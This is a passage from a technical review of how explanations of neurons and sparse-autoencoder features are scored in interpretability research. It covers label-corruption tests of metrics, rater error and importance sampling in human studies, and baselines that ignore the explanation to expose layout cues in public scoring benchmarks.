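| AUPRC | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.841 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.814 |
| Precision | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.804 |
| AUROC | 0.997 | 0.714 | 0.765 |
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.786 | 0.722 |
| Mean activation difference | 0.999 | 0.187 | 0.695 |
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.672 |
| Pearson, top-and-random | 0.999 | 0.437 | 0.661 |
| Spearman, top-and-random | 0.653 | 0.178 | 0.342 |
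| Spearman | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.085 |

Almost every metric is nearly perfect when tested with only the original classes. These classes don't overlap, so no wrong label is a broader or narrower version of the right one. The superclasses add such labels, and recall falls from 0.999 to 0.083. If a neuron responds to one breed of dog, "dog" has the same recall as the breed's name. The mean activation difference also falls sharply, but because of labels that are too narrow. A neuron that responds to all dogs has high activations on each breed.

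Top-and-random sampling hurts Pearson correlation but helps Spearman correlation, which rises from 0.085 to 0.342. Removing most of the inactive inputs also removes most of the irrelevant ranks. This fits Anthropic's finding that the two correlations gave almost the same results on a sample with many strong activations.

Pearson correlation had the highest average, but AUPRC came first in all three settings where the labels came from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a text describes an image. With the superclasses included, for example, AUPRC scored 0.751 and Pearson correlation 0.703. AUPRC uses only the order of the predictions, so perhaps it did better because SigLIP orders the images better than it estimates the probabilities. The result matters for automated interpretability, where a model usually has to supply the labels.

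Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that continuous metrics tend to do better because converting activations to yes-or-no values discards information, and no single threshold suits every neuron. They warn against relying too heavily on this ranking because most of the neurons are output neurons, which may differ systematically from hidden ones.

### Why cosine similarity is sensitive to the mean

Cosine similarity came a close second, but its result for one group of bird-attribute neurons fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation. The results of the other metrics stayed the same.

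Large constant activations make cosine similarity favour common concepts. If a neuron has nearly the same value *b* on all *n* inputs, and *k* of them have the label, the similarity is approximately

*bk* / (*b*√*n* × √*k*) = √(*k*/*n*).

A concept present in half of the images then scores 0.71, and one present in 5% scores 0.22, regardless of what the neuron responds to. The paper lists cosine similarity among the metrics that pass, but the poster by Oikarinen and colleagues recommends only Pearson correlation, AUPRC, F1 and IoU.

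### Tests that generate new inputs

When a generative model writes the inputs that count as matches, all other inputs count as non-matches, even though some may contain the concept. The labels are therefore incomplete from the start, much as in the Missing Labels Test.

Researchers usually combine such labels with the mean activation difference or with a version of AUROC that swaps the roles of the two lists. These metrics are a sensible choice here because a few missing labels barely affect them, but for the same reason they barely penalize an explanation that is too narrow. In *Semantic Regexes*, for example, a model writes ten texts meant to activate the feature, and the score compares them with ten random texts. Ten texts about dogs would all activate the pet feature and ten random texts probably would not, so the explanation "dogs" would score as well as "pets".

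*SAEExplainer* (2026) used this approach to compare two explanations of an SAE feature. Texts written from an existing explanation about web development instructions did not activate the feature at all. The paper's own explanation named the programming language Dart and particular objects in Dart code, and texts written from it activated the feature strongly. This is good evidence that the first explanation is too broad, but it can't show whether the second leaves out other things that activate the feature.

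Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining generated inputs with a test on existing data, as Huang and colleagues did in their audit. Another solution is to have a second model label all the inputs, including those not generated from the explanation.

### Random damage and real mistakes

The researchers see failing either test as a reason not to rely on a metric by itself, but they don't think passing both makes a metric good. For example, they took the harmonic mean of recall and the swapped version of AUROC, and this combined metric passed both tests on idealised neurons at every frequency. In the known-concept test with superclasses, however, it scored 0.889 with the true labels but only 0.008 with SigLIP's. A good metric also can't fix a badly constructed test, and Chen later showed that simple rules can score well without using the explanation.

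Real explanations do not leave out matches at random. In the pet example with strong hamsters, deleting half of the labels at random lowers the Pearson correlation of "pets" from 0.58 to about 0.41, so the metric passes. Deleting the labels for dogs and cats instead reduces the explanation to "hamsters" and raises the correlation to 0.96. The idealised neurons can't reveal this weakness because all their active values are equal.

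To check whether randomly damaged labels are realistic, the researchers repeated the tests with real categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific. They replaced each ImageNet class with its smallest superclass, and each superclass with its largest subclass. Each metric passed or failed as it had before. Pearson correlation fell on 99.6% of neurons with the superclasses and on all neurons with the subclasses.

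Oikarinen and colleagues call the results essentially identical to those with random labels. The pass/fail verdicts are the same, but some success rates differ. In the Extra Labels Test, the success rate of AUROC rose from 17% to 52%, and that of Pearson correlation on top-and-random samples rose from 47% to 70%. One possible reason is that a real superclass often has more than twice as many images as the class, so it adds more false positives. With real subclasses, F1 and IoU passed only narrowly, at just under 92%. The check covers only output neurons, which are trained to respond to their whole category, whereas a hidden feature may respond much more strongly to one part of its concept.

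The cut-off of 0.001 is very low, but the main conclusions do not depend on it. When the researchers raised the cut-off to 0.01, all five passing metrics stayed above 90% for the ImageNet output neurons. The researchers also suggest a stricter definition, under which a metric passes only if its score falls by at least a fixed amount, however rare the concept is. F1 meets this definition on idealised neurons, with a drop of one third at every concept frequency, but accuracy can't meet it because its drop is proportional to the frequency.

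In practice, a drop also has to be larger than the sampling error. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derived bounds on this error for several metrics. For accuracy, the error stays below

√[log(2/δ) / (2*n*)]

with probability at least 1 − δ, where *n* is the number of inputs. About 740 inputs therefore guarantee an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence. For precision (which the paper calls recall), only the inputs that match the explanation count towards *n*. If one input in 1,000 matches, the same guarantee requires about 740,000 inputs. In their simulations, accuracy had the smallest error of the five metrics compared, but it is nearly useless for rare concepts. A stable score can still be uninformative.

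Research on classification metrics offers some independent support for Pearson correlation. Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue that the yes/no form of Pearson correlation should replace AUROC as the standard metric. Oikarinen and colleagues describe AUPRC as designed for imbalanced data, but McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, showed that it is not generally better than AUROC for such data. It can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. For a feature that is active often in computer code and rarely in prose, AUPRC might reward a better description of the code more than an equally improved description of the prose. The label tests support only the narrower claim that doubling the labels of a rare concept lowers AUPRC substantially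 and AUROC hardly at all.

None of the real units in these experiments was an SAE feature. The idealised neurons come closest because they have exact zeros and low frequencies, but they do not vary in strength, and many SAE features are active on fewer than one token in 10,000. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) provides some informal evidence from SAE features in models that recommend items to users. It reports that Pearson correlation was better than AUROC at reflecting how well a feature matched an item attribute.

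## Vision neurons: from rating the strongest images to estimating correlation

Few concepts have complete labels like ImageNet's, so researchers usually grade explanations of vision neurons by paying people to look at the images that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the explanation fits. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a method for matching neurons to a list of words, is typical. Three raters per neuron saw the ten most activating images and rated how much they agreed with the description on a five-point scale. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) used similar ratings to compare its own method, Describe-and-Dissect (DnD), with three older ones. Raters picked DnD's description as the best more than twice as often as the strongest competitor's.

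If raters answer only yes or no, the score is the share of the strongest images that fit the explanation. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that this is recall, where the neuron counts as active only on the images shown. If all ten images show pets, "animals" scores as well as "pets". A score on a five-point scale only approximates recall, because a rater may mark down an explanation for being vague.

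The ten images are also only 0.02% of the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set, and the test ignores every weaker activation. The test is also probably easy, because the explanation often comes from much the same images. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes giving the most activating images to an explainer as the existing approach for vision models.

Another kind of human test uses no written explanation. As *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) recounts, Borowski and colleagues showed people the images that activate a neuron most and least, then asked which of two new images also activates it strongly. This tests only whether people can reject images from the low end of the activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues later found that neurons quickly become harder to understand as the test includes more of the range between the extremes.

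### How much the strongest images matter

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn and recorded how the model's accuracy and loss changed on every validation image. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the most strongly activating images.

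| Most activating images | Share of all images | Share of the effect, all layers | Share of the effect, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of the top 15 images matters almost nine times as much as an average image, but together they account for only 0.26% of the effect. MILAN, an earlier method, writes its descriptions from 15 images.

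These figures do not apply to SAE features. Setting an activation to zero changes nothing if it is already zero, so zeroing a feature that is active on 0.1% of images affects only those images. The weaker activations among them may still matter a great deal.

A neuron's weaker activations can also have a different meaning from its strongest ones. Neuron 136 in ResNet-50's last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dogs and similar animals. The explanation "snow sports" would do well in a test with the top ten images, because raters would never see the dogs.

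### Weighted sums of concepts

Oikarinen and Weng proposed describing a neuron as a sum of concepts with different weights. Their explanation of neuron 136 begins "2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled". The predicted activation for an image *x* is

*s*(*x*) = Σⱼ *wⱼ* *P*(concept *j* is present in *x*).

The probabilities come from labels or from SigLIP, the image-and-text model that also supplied labels in the known-concept tests. A regression with a sparsity penalty first finds weights that predict the neuron's activation on all the training images. The method then builds a short explanation one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and keeps the one that most reduces the squared error. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another one would barely help.

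The researchers scored the explanations by Pearson correlation on 10,000 held-out images, with a different SigLIP model as the simulator. This corresponds to OpenAI's random-only scoring but uses far more examples. The table gives the average correlations for the last block of ResNet-50, along with the ablation scores, which measure how well the predictions can replace the neuron's real activations.

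| Method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear Explanations, from labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear Explanations, from SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The ablation scores are about what one would expect from the correlations, even though they look much worse. After the best linear fit, the errors in the predicted activations are √(1 − *r*²) times as large as those from always predicting the mean. If the model's loss changes in proportion to the error, the ablation score is 1 − √(1 − *r*²), or roughly *r*²/2. A correlation of 0.38 then gives an ablation score of about 0.07. Oikarinen and Weng found a quadratic relationship between the two scores, so correlation predicts the ablation score here, although it makes an explanation look better.

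Much of the improvement comes from using several concepts. The SigLIP version used an average of 4.7 for each of these neurons. When a later comparison limited it to one concept, its correlation fell to 0.24, still above CLIP-Dissect's 0.19.

### A second meaning behind one score

PRISM, a method for language models, gives each feature five separate descriptions instead of a weighted sum. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activations, spread evenly over that range. They grouped the texts into five clusters by meaning, and a language model described each cluster from the 20 texts in it that activated the feature most. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but it turned out to respond to several things, including quantities and indefinite articles.

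A single score can easily hide such a second meaning. If a rare feature has two meanings that are equally common and activate it equally strongly, an explanation that covers only one of them has a Pearson correlation of about 0.71, as "dogs" did. If the uncovered meaning activates the feature only a third as strongly, it supplies a tenth of the squared activation, and the correlation rises to 0.95. In both cases, the explanation could get a perfect score on a test that uses texts generated from it.

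Kopf and colleagues used a test of that kind. A language model wrote ten texts for each description, and the score was the AUROC for separating the feature's activations on these texts from its activations on 1,000 random texts. For GPT-2 XL's neurons, OpenAI's single explanations averaged 0.64. PRISM's five descriptions per neuron averaged 0.65, but the best of the five averaged 0.85.

The 0.85 means that at least one of the five descriptions usually fits well, but the others may not. A method with five attempts also has an advantage over a method with one. When the researchers increased the number of clusters, the best score rose and the average fell. Neither score measures how much of the feature's activity the five descriptions cover together, and PRISM uses no activity below the top 1%.

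For SAE features in Google's Gemma model, PRISM's average was only 0.43, worse than guessing. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons can be described more reliably than SAE features. Part of the difference may come from the formula, which, like Puri and colleagues' formula, counts ties as losses. Ties are common for SAE features but almost never occur for neurons.

### A few wrong answers and a rare concept

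If raters labeled all the images instead of only the strongest, researchers could calculate a correlation. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses Pearson correlation in a study with paid raters because it had passed the tests with deliberately wrong labels. But raters make mistakes, and these distort the correlation far more when a concept is rare.

Each ImageNet class covers 50 of the 50,000 validation images. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 50 images of one class, and the explanation correctly names that class. A rater who is wrong 3% of the time misses one or two of the 50 and wrongly marks about 1,500 of the other 49,950. Only 3% of the marked images then belong to the class, and the correlation between the rater's marks and the neuron's activations drops from 1 to 0.17.

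In general, if a share *p* of the images contains the concept and a rater errs at rate η in both directions, the correlation is

*r* = (1 − 2η) √[*p*(1 − *p*) / (*q*(1 − *q*))],

where *q* = *p*(1 − η) + (1 − *p*)η is the share of images that the rater marks. The table gives the score of a perfect explanation.

| Rater error | Concept in 1 of 2 images | 1 of 10 | 1 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
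| 3% | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 23% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

The last row is the realistic one, because the researchers estimated an error rate of about 23% for the raters they hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace. A majority vote among three such raters would be wrong 13% of the time and give a correlation of 0.07 for the rarest concept. Even nine raters per image would raise the correlation only to 0.16.

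Better raters would help. Three of the authors scored 0.77 on a standard measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, when they rated the images of a trial study. The paid raters scored 0.40 on the same images, and only 0.19 and 0.27 on the two models tested in the main study. Some explanations, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", were also hard to judge.

### Choosing which images to label

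The first remedy is model-guided importance sampling, which chooses the images that matter most for the correlation. Pearson correlation is the average of *zᵢuᵢ* over all the images, where *z* is the neuron's activation and *u* the label, each after subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Images with a large product contribute the most, so the ideal method draws each image with a probability proportional to the size of that product. The labels are unknown in advance, so SigLIP supplies a rough guess:

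1. Record the neuron's activation on every image and have SigLIP estimate whether the concept is present.
2. Draw 80% of the images, on average, in proportion to |*zᵢûᵢ*|, where *û* is SigLIP's standardised estimate, and 20% completely at random.
3. Have people label the chosen images.
4. Weight each image by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), its probability in a uniform sample divided by its probability in this one.

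For the perfect neuron above, a uniform sample of 180 images would have only a 16% chance of including any image of the concept. If SigLIP's predictions are right, about 144 of the 180 draws in guided sampling come from the 50 relevant images. Weighting each of those draws by 0.00125 and each of the others by about 5 then restores the concept's true frequency.

The benefit depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. With 180 images per neuron, the average relative error of the estimated correlation fell from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP detected almost perfectly (an AUROC above 0.99). For concepts it detected little better than chance, the error stayed at about 27%.

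The method may work less well for sparse features. Suppose the explanation in the example also matches 50 images that do not activate the neuron. Their standardised activation is only −0.03, compared with 31.6 for the active images, so guided sampling almost never chooses them. A sample of 180 would include 0.18 of these false positives on average, no more than a uniform sample would. By contrast, the neurons in the study are active to varying degrees on most images, so an image that matches the explanation but activates the neuron weakly can still have a sizeable product.

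### Pooling the votes

The second remedy replaces majority voting with Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability, before anyone votes, that the image contains the concept. After *y* yes votes and *n* no votes, the probability becomes

π(1 − η)ʸηⁿ / [π(1 − η)ʸηⁿ + (1 − π)ηʸ(1 − η)ⁿ].

The researchers set π in two ways. The first uses 0.05 for every image, so only the human votes distinguish between images. The second uses SigLIP's estimate for each image. The table shows the resulting labels for three votes with an error rate of 23%.

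| Yes votes | Majority | π = 0.05 | SigLIP: 0.6 | SigLIP: 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.0003 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.00003 |

Two yes votes out of three are weak evidence for a rare concept, and the constant prior of 0.05 accounts for this. In the one-in-a-thousand example, using this prior raises the correlation from 0.07 to 0.12. SigLIP's estimates can remove many more false alarms, but they can also outweigh the human votes. If SigLIP gives a concept a very low probability, the label rises only to 0.04 even when all three people see the concept.

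### What the study cost and how accurate it was

One rating of one image costs $0.004, so three ratings for all 50,000 images would cost $600 per explanation. The study used 180 images with three raters each, which cost $2.16 per explanation, or $2,160 for 1,000 explanations. The researchers estimate that reaching the same accuracy with uniform sampling and majority voting would have cost about $90,000. They attribute about a 13-fold reduction in cost to the sampling and about a threefold reduction to the pooling.

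A 2025 version of the paper reported a larger saving, from $108,000 to $720, with 90 images and two raters. Its expected relative error was 12% with SigLIP's prior and 16% with the constant one. In the final version, the expected errors are 20% and 25%, even with three times as many ratings. At those rates, an estimate of a true correlation of 0.20 would typically be off by about 0.04 or 0.05. Averaging over many neurons reduces random errors, but mistaken labels still lower scores overall.

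SigLIP without human votes had about 15% more error than the study's combined method, but slightly less than human votes alone at this budget. *Beyond Top Activations* recommends SigLIP alone for fewer than 100 ratings per explanation, the combination for 100 to 1,000, and human votes alone above that. These thresholds come from ten neurons with fairly unambiguous ImageNet classes, which SigLIP probably recognises better than most concepts.

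### Which explanations did best

The researchers compared five methods on 100 random neurons from each of two image classifiers with different architectures, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. INVERT chooses labels by AUROC, and MAIA is a language-model agent that investigates neurons. To keep the comparison simple, they limited Linear Explanations and INVERT to one concept per neuron. The table gives the average estimated correlations.

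| Method | ResNet-50, human votes | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16, human votes | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| INVERT | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| DnD | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| MAIA | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. Its lead was largest where SigLIP contributed to the labels, and SigLIP also contributed to these explanations, so some of the lead may reflect agreement between related models. The lead over DnD and MAIA was statistically significant in all four columns, but the lead over CLIP-Dissect was not significant for either network with human votes alone.

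A separate test supports the ranking. The researchers picked the ResNet-50 neuron whose explanation was closest in meaning to a new class, such as one from the image dataset CIFAR-10, and measured how well that neuron detected the class. Neurons chosen through Linear Explanations averaged an AUROC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.76 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.75 for INVERT and 0.70 for DnD.

DnD clearly beat CLIP-Dissect in the earlier ratings, but its lead disappeared on ResNet-50 with human votes and reversed in the other three columns. The comparison is not exact, because the two studies used different neurons and the later one replaced the language model in DnD. *Beyond Top Activations* plausibly attributes the change to DnD and MAIA concentrating on the strongest images, which makes their explanations too specific to cover weaker activations. Raters who see only the strongest images cannot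 notice this problem. The researchers expect such methods to do better on SAE features, which more often have a single meaning.

Correlation also showed that even the best explanations predict little of a neuron's activation. An average correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.06 after a linear fit, though rater errors and the one-concept limit lower the scores. Some neurons have a simple explanation. One in ViT-B/16 seems to respond only to ibex and mountain goats, and its explanation scored above 0.5. No ResNet-50 neuron had a very high score, and one responds to both trains and invertebrates.

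## Scores earned without reading the explanation

Even a well-chosen metric can give a high score to predictions that don't use the explanation. Test builders choose where to cut each text, which texts to include and, in fuzzing, which tokens to mark, and any of these choices can reveal the answers. In a December 2026 study, Chen measured how much they reveal in four public scoring systems. In stored fuzzing tests for GPT-2 Small, counting the marked tokens in each text gave a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that read the explanations.

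### Rules that ignore the explanation

Chen calls a rule explanation-free if it ignores the explanation and the words of the text and uses only the layout of the test (token positions, marks, and which text each token belongs to). An example is "Predict a strong activation on the middle token."

The idea comes from research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that the answer should depend on both sentences. But *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that a simple classifier trained on the hypotheses alone correctly labelled a large part of the standard test sets. Researchers in machine translation use a similar check. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes "sentinel" metrics, some of which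 rate a translation using only the source text. A sound method for comparing metrics should rank these near the bottom.

Chen proposes a standard with two conditions. Let *S* be the best score that any of a chosen set of explanation-free rules gets on the same test. A score is evidence about an explanation only if

score with the real explanation > *S*, and score with a shuffled explanation ≤ *S*,

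where a shuffled explanation is one that belongs to a different feature.

Paulo and colleagues had earlier checked something close to the second condition. They found that random explanations had a median fuzzing score of 0.51, about the same as guessing, while real ones had 0.76. The real explanations clearly helped the language model, but this comparison doesn't show how well a rule could score using only the marks.

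### The peak in the middle of the window

The website Neuronpedia publishes SAE features with their explanations and scores. For the GPT-2 Small features in the study, it stores each activating example as a window of 17 tokens, cut around the strongest activation. Among 500 random features, 91.3% of these windows peak on the ninth token, the middle one. A rule that predicts 1 on the middle token and 0 on all others gets an average Pearson correlation of 0.732.

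The earlier formula for a yes/no prediction, √[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *p* + κ²)], shows how high a correlation this rule could reach. *p* is the share of tokens in the middle of a window, 1/17, and κ is the relative spread of the activations on those tokens. A stored set usually has 20 activating windows and 5 inactive ones. If the feature were active only on the middle token, and equally strongly in all 20 activating windows, κ would be 0.5 and the correlation 0.89. The actual correlation is lower because strengths vary and neighbouring tokens are often active too.

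Simulators that read the explanations scored lower than this rule. Chen mainly used Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. It averaged a correlation of 0.478 on the stored windows. The open model Llama 3.1 8B, with OpenAI's original simulation procedure, got 0.386.

Jev therefore fails the proposed standard on these windows, although its score clearly depends on the explanations, because it kept only 6% of that score when they were shuffled. Failing means that a reader can't tell from the score alone, here 0.478, whether the simulator ignored the explanation or exploited the layout. It doesn't show that the simulator did either. A simulator can also pass when the explanations add little. If the best rule scored 0.90, a simulator that scored 0.91 with real explanations and 0.89 with shuffled ones would pass, even though the real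 explanations added only 0.02. The size of the simulator's lead over the rule and over its own shuffled score therefore matters, as well as whether it leads.

The position cue comes from the way the website cuts its windows, so other data may not have it. For 12 features of Gemma 2 2B, the stored windows have 127 tokens and can peak anywhere, and the middle-token rule scores 0.003. But joining short windows doesn't remove the cue. When Chen combined four into each longer passage, a rule that marked the four midpoints scored 0.496, slightly more than Jev's 0.476.

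### Marks that give away the answer

Fuzzing requires both correct and incorrect marks. For the incorrect ones, EleutherAI at first chose random inactive tokens within activating texts, matching the average number of marked tokens across all examples. Neuronpedia instead marks tokens in inactive texts, in what it describes as "the same proportion" as in activating texts.

The software behind the stored tests, however, marked only the tokens in an activating text whose activation was at least 30% of the highest in that text. It averaged the number of active tokens per activating text, including those below the 30% cutoff, rounded up, and marked that many tokens in each inactive text. Suppose every activating text has three active tokens, with the values 10, 2 and 1. Each activating text then gets one mark and each inactive text gets three. In the GPT-2 tests, activating texts averaged 1.9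 marks and inactive texts averaged 3.6.

Within one test, all the inactive texts have the same number of marks, and the counting rule answers "yes" to any text with a different number. It is right about every inactive text and wrong about the 6% of activating texts that have the same number as the inactive ones, so its balanced accuracy is (0.94 + 1)/2, or 0.97. On 27 stored tests of the Gemma features, it reached 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language models.

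This rule requires knowing the number of marks in the inactive texts. A weaker version assumes that number is the largest count among the unlabelled test texts, and answers "yes" for any text with fewer marks. It scored 0.905 on the GPT-2 features. Chen then fixed the rule before testing it on 500 new features, where it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On the Gemma tests, its lead was too uncertain to count.

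The positions of the marks are also informative. The software reset its random-number generator before marking each inactive text, so it kept choosing the same positions, which rarely included the middle one. A rule that answers "yes" if the middle token is marked scored 0.979. If the random positions were drawn anew for each text, the rule would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the language models' scores.

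Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by running the scoring software again. The reconstruction reproduced the order of the texts in all 2,030 stored tests, which would be very unlikely with the wrong random seed or mark count. Even so, the website may have run a slightly different version of the software.

EleutherAI's current scoring software, delphi, marks tokens in positions that can reveal whether a text is activating. In 32-token windows, it always marks the 25th token of an inactive text but rarely marks that token in an activating one. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the 25th token is unmarked has a balanced accuracy of 0.978. A setting that centres the windows on the peak activation reduces this rule's accuracy to chance. But inactive texts also have other marks in fixed positions, and with the same setting a rule based on the last token scores 0.994.

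The standard is therefore only as good as the rules a researcher thinks to try. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, made this point about natural language inference. They built a dataset in which one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together gave away the answer. The task was trivial for a classifier that saw both sentences, but one that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance. The same thing happened with real data, where a classifier that read only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, though a single noun should barely help.

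### Differences within and between texts

The third cue affects simulation scores that combine several texts, as OpenAI's top-and-random test does. A simulator can get credit for distinguishing the strongly activating texts from the random ones even if it can't predict which tokens are active.

To separate the two kinds of credit, let *aₛₜ* be the true activation on token *t* of text *s*, *āₛ* the mean for that text, and *ā* the mean for all tokens. Each deviation from the overall mean has two parts:

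*aₛₜ* − *ā* = (*aₛₜ* − *āₛ*) + (*āₛ* − *ā*).

The predictions *cₛₜ* split in the same way. Multiplying the two deviations and adding over all tokens gives four sums. Two of them multiply a within-text deviation by a between-text one. These are zero, because the between-text part is constant within a text and the within-text deviations of each text add up to zero. What remains is

Σ(*aₛₜ* − *ā*)(*cₛₜ* − *c̄*) = Σ(*aₛₜ* − *āₛ*)(*cₛₜ* − *c̄ₛ*) + Σ(*āₛ* − *ā*)(*c̄ₛ* − *c̄*).

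The sums of squares split likewise. Let ηₐ² be the share of the activations' sum of squares that comes from differences between text means, and η꜀² the same share for the predictions. Let *w* be the correlation of the within-text deviations, and *b* the correlation of the text means, weighted by text length. Dividing by the square roots of the total sums of squares gives

*r* = *w*√[(1 − ηₐ²)(1 − η꜀²)] + *b*ηₐη꜀.

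If a prediction is constant within each text, the first term is zero and η꜀ is 1, so *r* = *b*ηₐ. Such a prediction can score at most ηₐ, which it reaches by giving each text its true mean activation.

Suppose a test of the pet feature has two texts, "The dog barked loudly" and "The train was late". The activations are 0, 8, 0, 0 in the first and all zero in the second. Their total sum of squares is 56, of which 8 comes from the difference between the two texts' means, so ηₐ is √(8/56), or 0.38. The table splits the scores of four predictions into parts, which may not add up exactly because of rounding.

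| Basis of the prediction | First text | Second text | Within | Between | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Words for pets" | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| "Pets and what they do" | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| "Texts about pets" | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Second token of every text | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.65 |

For "pets and what they do", the within-text products add up to 4 and the between-text products to 2. The predictions' sum of squares is 1.5, so the denominator is √(56 × 1.5), or 9.17. The two parts are therefore 4/9.17 and 2/9.17.

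An explanation that gives only the topic earns only between-text credit, while one that identifies particular words also earns within-text credit. Even the perfect explanation gets 0.14 of its score from the difference between the texts, because a text about a dog has a higher mean activation. For a feature that is active on nearly every token of legal documents, the topic is the right explanation, and almost all of its credit should come from differences between texts. Top-and-random tests are a problem because their texts differ so much. For example, "animals" would distinguish these two texts as well as "pets" would.

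In the last row of the table, a rule about position gets its entire score from the within-text part, and its total equals that of a roughly correct explanation. Splitting the score therefore can't replace a test without position cues.

Chen applied the formula to 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's release. Predicting each text's true mean for all of its tokens gave an average correlation of 0.288, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. In a hypothetical test with ten 64-token texts, ηₐ would be 0.29 if the neuron were equally active on ten tokens in each of five texts and inactive elsewhere. It would be 0.09 if only one token were active in each of those five texts, so the cue is weaker for features that respond to isolated words.

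The 0.288 score is an upper limit, because reaching it requires the true activations. A rule that uses only the order of the texts in OpenAI's files scores 0.227. The five strongly activating texts always come first, so the rule predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for the rest. That rule beat GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons.

GPT-4 never saw that order, so it can't have used it. Its predictions had an average within-text correlation of 0.143, so it had some ability to pick out tokens. The comparison shows only that a pooled score of 0.16 is too low to demonstrate that ability without the split.

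The split also affects which simulator looks better. Given the same explanations, Jev scored 0.197 on these neurons, 0.037 more than GPT-4. About 0.027 of that lead came from differences between texts and 0.010 from differences within them. Jev had no lead by Spearman correlation, scoring 0.074 compared with 0.083 for GPT-4.

Machine translation has the same problem. *Ties Matter* (2023) distinguishes a correlation over all translations from an average of correlations computed separately for each source sentence or translation system. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) compared four quality metrics with a measure of whether the translation worked in conversation. Across ten systems together, the Spearman correlations were between 0.30 and 0.53. Within each of the two best systems, all four were lower, and some were near zero. The metrics separated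 weak systems from strong ones, but were much worse at detecting a strong system's failures.

### Building tests without the cues

Chen recommends publishing every score alongside the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation, and every simulation score alongside its within-text part. Chen also recommends building the tests differently. To remove the position cue, Chen cut new windows from ordinary web text for 49 of the GPT-2 features. Each feature had five random windows and up to five 64-token windows in which it was active, with the peak at a random position.

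Chen discarded a first version of random cutting because it drew each position only from those available near the peak, which made peaks cluster at both ends of the windows. In the final version, the middle-token rule scored 0.003.

| Prediction | Average *r* |
|---|---|
| Jev, real explanations | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanations | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, real explanations | 0.194 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, shuffled explanations | 0.019 |
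| Best position for each feature, chosen from the true activations | 0.171 |
| True mean of each text | 0.166 |

Jev did better with the real explanation than with the shuffled one for 46 of the 49 features. Of its 0.331, 0.285 came from within texts, and since position no longer helps, this is good evidence that the explanations contain information about particular tokens. Llama also clearly used them. The last two rows of the table rely on the true answers, so a simulator doesn't have to beat them to show that it uses the explanation. Jev beat the text means for 34 of 49 features, but this was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests.

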